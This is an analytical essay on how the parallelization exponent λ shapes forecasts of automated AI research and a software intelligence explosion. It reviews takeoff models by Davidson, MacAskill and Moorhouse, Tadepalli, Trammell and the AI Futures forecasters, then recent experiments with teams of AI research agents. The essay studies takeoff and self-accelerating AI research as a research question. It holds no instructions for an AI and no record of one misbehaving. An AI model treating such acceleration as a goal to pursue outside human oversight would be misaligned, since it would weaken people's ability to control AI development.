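*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, examines whether scientific fields become crowded as they grow. It covers 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. As a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. As fields grew, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

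Chu and Evans blame limited attention. Reviewers and readers who face thousands of new papers fall back on well-known work, and good new ideas face too much competition to gain a following. This problem is distinct from duplication and waiting, because researchers could still fail to absorb each other's findings even if every paper were original and on time.

Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. In their fitted curve, about half of the papers are disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, about a quarter at 10,000 and about an eighth at 100,000. The share falls, but the number of disruptive papers a year still rises, from about 500 to 2,500 and then 12,500. Each tenfold increase in papers brings about five times as many disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of 0.7. On this evidence, the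 marginal paper is worth about 70 percent of the average one, a much milder effect than the "stagnation" that Chu and Evans say too many papers can lead to.

Even 0.7 may exaggerate the loss, because reference lists have grown longer. A paper that cites more earlier work is more likely to be cited alongside some of it, which lowers the paper's disruption score even if the paper is good. But the calculation also assumes that a disruptive paper is worth the same in a field of any size. If readers in a field of 100,000 papers a year overlook many of the disruptive ones, those papers do less for progress than they would in a small field, and λ would be lower. The 0.7 is also an exponent on papers. If researchers in big fields publish more papers each, the number of researchers has grown less than the number of papers, and the exponent on researchers would be higher.

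## Forecasts of automated AI research, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters of AI progress took the idea production function, including λ, from growth economics. Tom Davidson used it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more computing power AI would need to go from performing 20 percent of them to performing all of them. He then used a growth equation to calculate how much the combined research effort of people and machines would improve software. The calculation gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI with Davidson's settings, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with later data on chips and algorithms.

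Davidson set λ at 0.7. Forecasters call λ a parallelization penalty, which is confusing because a lower value means a heavier penalty. A critic of the report lowered it to 0.1 and found that full automation came five years later with Davidson's best-guess settings. Another reader got a delay of two or three years with other settings. These delays are short for such a large change in λ. A thousandfold rise in researchers speeds up research 126-fold when λ is 0.7, but only doubles the pace when λ is 0.1. The delay is probably limited because developers in the model keep buying chips whatever λ is.

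The critic thought AI research would suffer more duplication than most fields, because it is lucrative and matters for national security, so everyone pursues the same goals, and because companies like Microsoft and Google will not pool their automated researchers. Davidson replied that part of the penalty for human researchers comes from their average ability falling as a field grows, which would not happen with copies of an AI model. But he granted that his penalty might still be too small.

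### Where the exponents come from

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set λ at 0.75. They took the value from Bloom and colleagues, who had used it as an alternative to their main assumption of 1. At 0.75, a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up progress about thirtyfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse asked how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. The pace has to rise tenfold, which takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times as much effort if λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.75. Because ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, effort must also grow by about 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4 percent, a further 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two gives about 620, compared with 290 if λ is 1 and about 9,000 if λ is 0.4. Their conclusion would hold for any of these values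 of λ, because their cautious scenario has AI research effort growing ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

They also cite a reason to think λ is higher for AI. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that about half of the apparent crowding is a decline in the average ability of researchers, since the most talented people enter research first. If half of the gap between 0.75 and 1 disappears for AI, λ is about 0.88, and a thousandfold rise in effort speeds up progress 422-fold instead of 178-fold.

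Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume only that λ is at most 1. They study whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. This depends first on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, for example by designing the experiments more carefully. If researchers can do so easily, an explosion requires λ to exceed β. If they can't, the chips cap research effort, and an explosion can't happen at any λ unless ideas get easier to find as AI advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

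One study used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether researchers and chips can substitute for each other. They were good substitutes when chips were measured by raw computing power, but not substitutes at all when chips were measured by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Under either measure, λ, which describes how much duplication reduces the return to extra research effort, can't be estimated from these data, because the cheapest mix of staff and chips for a given amount of research is the same whatever λ is.

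The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, discounts additional labor and computing power separately. It raises coding labor to the power 0.5, so a hundred times as much labor counts as ten times as much, and it raises the computing power available for experiments to the power 0.65. It then combines the two so that a shortage of either can limit progress. The forecasters estimate that the speedup from unlimited coding labor is between 2-fold and 201-fold. If it is 20-fold, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold rise in coding labor on the same chips speeds up research only about threefold.

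But the fastest scenarios depend on "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, rather than on coding labor. Taste multiplies the pace of research directly, with no exponent to reduce it, so the condition for an explosion driven by taste alone does not include λ. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose parameters that gave such an explosion a 38 percent chance. He also judged that the model slightly understates the chance of a very fast takeoff, partly because a project with a lot of labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of the parameters have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses.

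*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to a network of industries. Progress in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, when growth becomes infinite, within six years.

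None of these forecasters justifies an exponent with a count of scooped papers, contested patents or repeated experiments. One group of economists assumed the 0.75, and another group of writers adopted it. The 0.4 used in online debates has an even weaker basis. A forecaster who used it called it about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Most counts of repeated work imply a λ of 0.8 or more, so the forecasters expect a heavier loss than repetition alone would explain. They could still be right, because λ also has to account for waiting and communication.

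### A thousand times as many researchers

The choice of λ matters enormously for a thousandfold rise in research effort, but only if λ stays the same all the way up. MacAskill and Moorhouse considered another possibility, which they credit to Trammell. If researchers first divide up the work that is easiest to divide, each further addition finds less that it can usefully do at the same time. They represented this by making the pace of progress rise with the logarithm of effort. A rise of N times in effort then multiplies the pace by

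1 + λ ln N

where λ is the exponent at today's level of effort and ln is the natural logarithm.

| λ today | Where the value appears | Pace after a thousandfold rise if λ is constant | Pace if λ falls as effort grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues, main calculations | 1,000-fold | 7.9-fold |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 178-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 report | 126-fold | 5.8-fold |
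| 0.5 | AI Futures Model, for coding labor before any shortage of chips | 32-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 0.4 | Online debates | 16-fold | 3.8-fold |

The highest pace is more than sixty times the lowest in the third column but only about twice the lowest in the last, so the shape of the curve matters more than the value of λ today. With a λ of 0.75, economists could hardly tell the two curves apart from the changes they usually observe, because ten percent more research effort raises the pace by 7.4 percent on one curve and 7.1 percent on the other.

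The ten-millionfold rise in the cautious scenario would speed up progress 178,000-fold if λ stayed at 0.75, but only 13-fold on the logarithmic curve. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speedup, so 13-fold is barely enough, even before ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that if the logarithmic curve is right, their case "no longer seems clear". They still expect a century of progress in a decade, because progress in mathematics or computer science could make up for delays in fields that need slow experiments, and abundant AI labor could make each experiment more informative. These arguments are reasons to doubt the logarithmic curve, but they are not based on measurements of it.

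### Why λ cancels

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which could create a feedback loop of self-sustaining acceleration. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in this loop. They list several things that might stop an acceleration, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

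The usual measure of the feedback is r, the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) brought this measure, called the returns to software research, into the debate. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many automated researchers. When r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for new ideas being harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, whereas when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

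Tadepalli objects that this treats all researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks without supplying any more labor. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

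For efficiency, the condition is λη > β, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency when the level of technology A rises by 1 percent. Dividing by β gives r = λη/β, which has to exceed 1. Nobody can observe λ, η or β on its own, but growth rates can stand in for them. When technology grows steadily, the idea production function requires

β g_A = λ g_R

where g_A is the growth rate of technology and g_R that of research effort. Efficiency grows at the rate g_E = η g_A. Substituting both into the formula for r gives

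r = λη/β = g_E / g_R

and λ has disappeared. This makes sense because crowding has already slowed the progress on record. A forecaster who divides past growth in efficiency by past growth in staff has therefore allowed for crowding without having to measure it.

Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task and found growth of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio, r, of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Other published estimates of r range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

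He measured capability by the longest tasks that AI can complete, using METR's data on how long those tasks take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimated that slightly under half of the growth came from better software and that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work still done by people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1, though its interval of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below 1.

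Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges consistent with the evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56 percent of them, capability returns in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He cautions that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which his four estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

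The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and including it could lower the figure a great deal. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill suppose that this computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the remaining third can grow, which divides the returns by about three, to below 1.

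Even where λ cancels, it determines how fast an explosion goes. Suppose r is 1.07, AI takes over all the research, and research effort immediately rises tenfold and then grows in step with efficiency. Efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about 7 months if λ is 1, 14 months if λ is 0.75 and 33 months if λ is 0.4. At the current rate of progress, the same rise would take seven and a half years.

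### The exponent has to stay the same

λ cancels only if its value during the explosion is the same as its value in the past. Tadepalli's data come from companies whose human staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. An explosion would involve numbers of researchers that nobody has observed, and λ isn't among the six quantities that he varied in the simulations, so neither the interval around 1.07 nor the 49 percent allows for a change in it.

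The estimate of 1.07 for λη/β comes from historical data, so it reflects the past value of λ, which the table assumes was 0.75. If λ changes while η and β stay the same, r changes in proportion to λ. The table's last column uses a lognormal distribution that matches Tadepalli's interval, and it ignores the capability condition.

| λ during the explosion | Central estimate of r | Share of cases with r above 1 |
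|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 79% |
| 0.75 (no change) | 1.07 | 56% |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 10% |

A fall in λ from 0.75 to 0.70 is enough to remove the central case for an explosion. λ could also rise if automated researchers coordinate better than people or if Ekerdt and Wu are right about falling ability. The table shows that the forecasters are right to ignore the level of λ but need to know whether it will change.

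### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell takes the objection further, arguing that at any given time there is a limit to how much research effort anyone can use. In the idea production function, R becomes the smaller of the available research effort and parallelization technology, his term for the tools and methods that let researchers divide the work, do it at the same time and combine the results. If a developer has a thousand times as many researchers but its tools support only fifty times as many, a λ of 0.75 gives a 19-fold speedup, and a further million researchers add nothing.

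In his robot factory, no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, but an accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting them test many changes at once instead of stopping the line for each one. His example from AI is Anthropic's work on teams of agents, which lets a single project use more computing power. Raising the ceiling takes research, however, which is subject to the same limits.

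Trammell describes three cases for what happens after AI takes over research, depending on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, a slower explosion follows. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing a lasting acceleration.

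Adding the ceiling to the idea production function shows roughly how demanding these cases are. Suppose the ceiling doubles p times whenever AI efficiency doubles. Once the ceiling limits research, acceleration continues only if p is greater than 1/r. If r is 2, a p of just over 0.5 is enough. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, p must be above about 0.93, so the ceiling must rise almost as fast as efficiency. Trammell's second case is then very narrow, and a ceiling that rises slightly too slowly makes growth slow down.

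Trammell argues that a developer could not make AI research perfectly parallel by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. Even if each parameter of a model with 10 trillion parameters had only two settings, a device that could store every version of the model would be so big that light would take much longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

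In practice, he sees two obstacles. The first is that experiments have serial steps, since each stage of a training run uses the results of the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or some other technical advance would shorten each run. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

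Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers, rather than of ways to use them, has usually held technology back. If so, research rarely reached the ceiling and past data could not have revealed it, which makes his claim hard to test with history. He thinks automating research will probably still produce an explosion in technology, and he does not conclude that the ceiling will prevent or even delay one. But he argues that nobody has measured one of the numbers on which the outcome depends.

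Forecasters have long disagreed about how much progress depends on steps that must happen in order. Some think of progress as a deep, narrow tree in which each result depends on the one before, so extra workers barely help. Others think of it as a wide tree, in which a developer who can pay for the computing power can get around any slow step. The paper on which Trammell's article draws suggests a test. Researchers could check whether each past improvement to a small language model's training program works without the others. If they all do, different teams could have found them simultaneously. If an improvement works only on top of an earlier one, it probably had to come later.

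One reader who passed the paper on to other forecasters thought coordination was the less lasting of the two obstacles. AI agents that could learn continually and share their internal states without putting them into words might plan together almost instantly. The reader did not expect this soon, and thought the serial steps in experiments would remain. The reader also noted that the ceiling applies to research, not to production. Robots that build more robots could still cause explosive economic growth, since twice as many factories make twice as many goods.

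In the debate over his report, Davidson had already suggested getting around a heavy penalty by running fewer copies at higher speed. If a developer has a thousand times as much AI labor as before and puts it all into more copies, the pace rises 178-fold with a λ of 0.75 and 16-fold with a λ of 0.4. If it instead runs a hundred times as many copies, each ten times as fast, the pace rises 316-fold or 63-fold. Speed helps more when crowding is worse. But it shortens only the thinking, so a training run that takes a week still takes a week.

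### A million copies of one model

Copies of one AI model should be easier to coordinate than people, but they tend to produce similar ideas, so using many copies could raise or lower λ.

Trammell expects shared knowledge and records to greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, but only once, since AI copies that already share everything can't gain more by sharing. Copies also won't leave to found a competitor, which he thinks could matter a great deal.

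But he calls the current lack of variety among copies "a severe limitation". The two proofs of July 2026 are consistent with that, since both teams credited the same model with the central idea.

Suppose a model tries 100 open problems. On 40 of them, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and on the other 60 it always fails. One copy will solve 20 problems on average. Ten copies will solve about 40, and so will a million. If five of the ten copies are replaced with copies of a different model that is equally good but has unrelated blind spots, the ten will solve about 62. Ten researchers with independent 20 percent chances of solving each problem would solve about 89.

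Shared records can keep copies of the model from repeating one another's experiments, and a single owner can assign the copies to different problems, which competing firms can't easily do. But shared records won't solve the 60 problems that are beyond the model. Counts of duplicated work would also miss these problems, because they leave out shared failures.

A team of copies with a good shared log might therefore duplicate almost nothing, which would suggest a λ near 1, and still gain little from doubling in size. How serious this problem is depends on how much developers can vary the copies. Trammell is optimistic about the long run because developers can alter an artificial network far more easily than a human brain. Tadepalli's freshmen illustrate another limit that more variety may not remove. If a problem requires a better researcher, many weaker ones may never solve it, even if they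 differ from one another.

By the same reasoning, forecasts based on headcount may understate what AI could do. An AI system much more capable than any person might make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could match. Tadepalli's model omits this possibility because it counts better-than-human work on a task only as higher efficiency. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, better research taste is the main source of an explosion.

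Trammell proposes directly measuring how the number of AI agents affects research progress. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This could show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Larger groups also use up the easy improvements sooner, so the experiment would need careful design to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

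## Experiments with many AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 several groups ran experiments close to the one Trammell proposed. They gave AI agents a problem with an automatic judge, a program that scores any attempted solution, and varied the number of agents or how the agents shared their work. One good attempt is enough for such a problem, as with Nelson's prototypes.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 12 tasks and more than 8,000 runs. The tasks include writing fast programs for graphics chips (GPUs), filling the gaps in a computer-checked mathematical proof, and using well readings to trace groundwater pollution to its source. Most agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours.

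### A hundred agents working alone

The simplest way to use many agents is to run them separately and keep the best result. Wang and colleagues did this with about 100 agents on each task. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the full group's improvement over a single agent, depending on the task, and 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 percent.

A short formula explains why the gains flatten. Suppose the agents' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average m and standard deviation s. The chance that an agent beats the average by z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best of N agents should land near the level that only one agent in N exceeds. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N), so the expected best score is about

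m + s √(2 ln N)

This overstates the gain somewhat, as the exact values show.

| Agents | √(2 ln N) | Exact gain, in standard deviations | Share of the gain from 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 61% |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 74% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 129% |

By the exact calculation, doubling the gain of 100 agents would take about two million agents. The calculation also gives 20 agents 74 percent of the gain of 100, which is in the middle of the measured range. The formula is less accurate when scores approach a limit. On one of the GPU tasks, the agents' scores clustered just below 12 and the best of 100 was 11.8, so a thousand agents would hardly have done better.

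### What shared notes add

Wang and colleagues also put agents into teams of ten. Each team had a forum where any member could post and read notes, but no manager or assigned work. On 8 of the 12 tasks, an average team scored higher than the best of ten separate agents. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its score was 27 percent higher on average. The table shows four of the tasks.

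| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the nodes of a graph | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| GPU program, first task | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| GPU program, second task | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

In their notes, agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, often with a tag such as WIN or FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Sharing matters most when agents can build on earlier progress. The formal proof is scored by the percentage of gaps filled, and an agent working alone has to fill the easy gaps before it gets to the hard ones, while a team member can start from a colleague's proof. Notes did not help on the second GPU task,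 where almost every attempt failed and the agents had little to share.

In the formula, a team raises the average m but uses ten agents on one attempt. Ten teams gain 1.54 standard deviations from luck, while 100 separate agents gain 2.51. If scores vary equally in both cases, a team must raise the average by at least 0.97 standard deviations to be worthwhile. On the 12 tasks, it raised the average by 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations.

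A single team of 100 agents makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from a lucky one among several. Ten teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 percent on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. A single team's average score fell on all four tasks when it grew from 64 agents to 100, as one would expect if the team had passed Trammell's ceiling on how much effort its tools can coordinate. But the evidence is thin, with only two 100-agent runs on three of the tasks and one on the fourth. The forum for a team of 100 also held thousands of posts, and its index listed only the newest 100 titles and whatever the agent had not yet read. A better forum might well have kept the larger team improving.

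### Agents that have the same idea

AI agents sometimes repeat each other's work far more than human researchers do in any of the records. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes six agents that worked on training a small language model without seeing each other's results. Within their first two experiments, five of the six found the same first improvement, halving the training batch. Duplicates took up about a third of the budget. Among protein researchers, by comparison, rivals scoop about 3 percent of projects.

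A shared record prevents many of these repeats, but not all. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that could read each other's notes and still built the same two features of a program within 13 minutes. In the first case, one agent submitted its version two minutes after the other and got an identical score. In the second, one agent had last checked the notes before the other posted its plan. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), each agent must claim a numbered slot before it starts, so two agents cannot claim the same approach. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), agents also repeat themselves, often writing nearly the same program again when the search procedure calls for a new one.

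Claims and logs stop agents from doing the same experiment twice, but they do not make agents think of different experiments. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are an example. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak model, and 1 meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

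Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that chose their own approaches with nine that each began with a different, loosely worded research direction. They sorted every idea into one of eleven families and tracked how evenly the agents were spread among them. The agents that chose their own approaches soon converged on a few families, such as training the model on its own predictions, even though they shared their findings. The agents with assigned directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. A longer list of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, worked much worse than the loose directions, partly because the list leaned toward the same few families. Each setting had only one team of nine, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

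In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) also found that agents with more varied ideas did better on MLE-bench, a collection of past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Performance fell when the researchers changed the prompt to narrow the ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger models produce better individual ideas but that each additional sample from them adds less variety. If this holds for research, λ could fall as models improve, because copies of the same model would produce similar ideas more often.

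Sharing findings can reduce variety. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, ran four agents on four GPU programming tasks, using two models and three setups. The agents either worked alone, shared findings, or shared findings and had specialized roles. One of the eight combinations of task and model failed under every setup. In the other seven, sharing without roles produced a faster program than working alone five times and a slower one twice, by 13 and 31 percent. Sharing with roles produced the fastest program all seven times. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so any single comparison could be luck. But if the three setups were equally good, a particular one would win all seven only about once in 2,200 tries.

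This seems to conflict with another result from Wang and colleagues. They tried teams in which one agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and on three tasks these teams did worse than agents working alone. The results probably differ because of what the organizer controlled. Wang's workers heard nothing from each other and had to wait for the manager. Zhou's agents each worked on the whole problem from a different angle, and Wen's agents chose their own experiments once they had a direction. Agents seem to do better when they start from different points, and worse when communication has to go through a manager.

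### Why two agents are worth less than two people

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation of why agents stop improving. They use an apple tree, as Price did, but their pickers never grab the same apple. Instead, agents can only pick apples up to a certain height, while people can pick the whole tree. The share of apples below that height is the agent's reach, which the formula here calls q. The share of apples still on the tree is

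q e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − q) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and agents can reach only the 40 lowest. In a week, a person picks 30 percent of all the apples left on the tree, and an agent picks 75 percent of the low apples that are left.

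| Weeks of work | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 66 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 97 | 40 |

In a single week, the agent picks as many apples as the person. An agent that follows a person finds 28 low apples left and picks 21 of them, as many as a second person would pick. But an agent that follows another agent finds only 10 low apples and picks 7.5. Unlimited agents would pick 40 apples in total, which people could do in about a week and a half. A test that shows one agent matching one person is therefore weak evidence of what a thousand agents can do.

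Cunningham and Shetty also fit the tree into Jones's growth equation. People's effort then has a constant exponent, as the equation assumes, while the exponent on agents' effort falls toward zero as they use up the apples within their reach. A better model raises the reach and sets off another burst of progress, which also flattens. In the forecasters' models, by contrast, better AI speeds up research permanently. Progress can still sustain itself in Cunningham and Shetty's model if each generation of agents finds enough new apples to raise the next generation's reach by more than its own reach rose.

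One analysis draws on evidence from early 2026. In one example, an agent that Andrej Karpathy set to improve the training of a small language model tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, for a gain of about 11 percent. The analysis gives two estimates of the total that agents could add to a well-studied program: about a week of professional work and about a month. Both are rough estimates from the record and apply to models from March 2026.

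The later experiments suggest that reach depends on more than the model. On the first GPU task in Wang's study, none of 100 separate agents scored above 11.8. Teams of ten copies of the same model that shared notes averaged 13.1, and the best of ten teams scored 16.5. Sharing notes therefore extended the model's reach, if 11.8 was its limit.

Agents can also get further by discarding notes. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents make smaller and smaller changes as their record of past attempts grows. They ran a lone agent three times on a task that asks for a program to run in as few steps as possible. The agent made no attempt in 532 of 763 turns, almost always declaring that it could go no further, and these empty turns took two thirds of the money. In one run, it repeatedly gave up at 1,710 steps but later got to 1,644. A team of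 four that periodically threw away everything except its best program and started again got down to 1,077. So part of what looks like a model's limit comes from how researchers run it, and better tools can move that limit without a better model.

### Which scores can become a λ

Most of these experiments report the best score at a deadline, but λ is about speed. If four times as many agents raise a score from 90 to 95 out of 100, the gain in speed could be large or small. Estimating λ requires comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score.

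Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, published enough to try this. They ran a research system on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours, with one, two, four or eight subagents that each had a GPU. Subagents worked separately but drew on a common store of earlier solutions. The score is the percentage of human entrants the system would have beaten, and the fitted law is

score = 100 g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631 t + 1) × log(4.854 N + 1)

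with t in hours, N the number of subagents and logarithms to base 10. Like the logarithmic curve that MacAskill and Moorhouse considered, it makes each further doubling of N add a roughly constant amount to g. The law fits the average scores closely, accounting for 98 percent of their variation. It also assumes that enough agents or enough time would bring a perfect score, which eight agents cannot test.

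| Subagents | Score after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

One subagent took 72 hours to reach 63.5. Eight subagents took an estimated five or six hours, interpolated from the measured times. That is about 13 times as fast, which gives a λ of 1.2. Part of the excess over 1 is real, because subagents built on each other's solutions. But a lone agent also slows down badly after the first day, which inflates the group's measured advantage.

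The step from four subagents to eight looks very different. Eight reached the four-subagent score of 71.2 in about 22 hours instead of 24, for a λ of about 0.15, and were no better than four after 72 hours. The fitted law predicts a gain of about four points at both 24 and 72 hours, so despite its overall fit, it is inaccurate at the step that matters most for larger groups. But the scores have standard errors of about 3.5 points, equivalent to nearly a twofold difference in time for eight subagents during the first day, so the true λ between four and eight could be anywhere from below zero to about 1. Changing the model made a clearer difference than doubling the agents. With Gemini 3.1 instead of Gemini 3.0, eight subagents scored 81.5 after 24 hours.

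Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran eight workers without the common store. These leveled off after about nine hours, at roughly the score one worker with its own store reached in 72 hours. They were about eight times as fast up to that score, which gives a λ of 1, but made almost no progress beyond it, so a single exponent cannot describe the whole run.

Wang's formula gives a similar result for separate agents that work in 12-hour rounds, starting over each time, until one reaches a target score. Wang and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it follows from the normal distribution they assume.

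| Target, in standard deviations above the average | Chance that one run reaches it | Average rounds for one agent | Average rounds for 100 agents | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 741 | 7.9 | 0.99 |

The same 100 agents, with the same slowly rising best score, therefore have a λ of 0.4 on an easy target and nearly 1 on a hard one. Most of them reach an easy target in the same round and repeat each other, while two successes in the same round are rare on a hard target. The slow growth of √(2 ln N) reflects how scores are spread out and is not by itself evidence of a low λ. But the last row holds only if the hard target can be reached at all. On the GPU task where scores bunched below 12, probably no number of separate agents would have reached 13.

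Tan's comparison of one agent with four cannot give a λ without more data. All setups had the same total budget, usually $20, so each of the four agents had a quarter of the money. On a programming contest puzzle, the four agents' average best score was 21 percent higher than the single agent's. On nanochat, which asks for a better way to train a small language model in five minutes, they did no better. The nanochat result could mean that four agents achieved as much in a quarter of the time as one did in the full time, for a λ of 1. Or the single agent might have stopped improving after spending $5, in which case the other three agents added nothing and λ is 0. The single agent's score at $5 would distinguish these two explanations. Wen's and Zhou's results cannot give a λ at all, because both compared groups of a constant size.

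Two features of these experiments bias their estimates of λ in opposite directions. Each task is a fixed problem that runs out of easy improvements, as Trammell warned, so large groups look less useful than they would in a field that keeps opening new problems. But every added subagent in AIRA2 came with its own GPU, which makes large groups look more useful. One team of 100 agents on Wang's first GPU task used 100 chips to test the programs and another 40 to run the model. In an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, added agents would not bring added chips, so λ for the agents' labor alone is probably lower than these experiments suggest.

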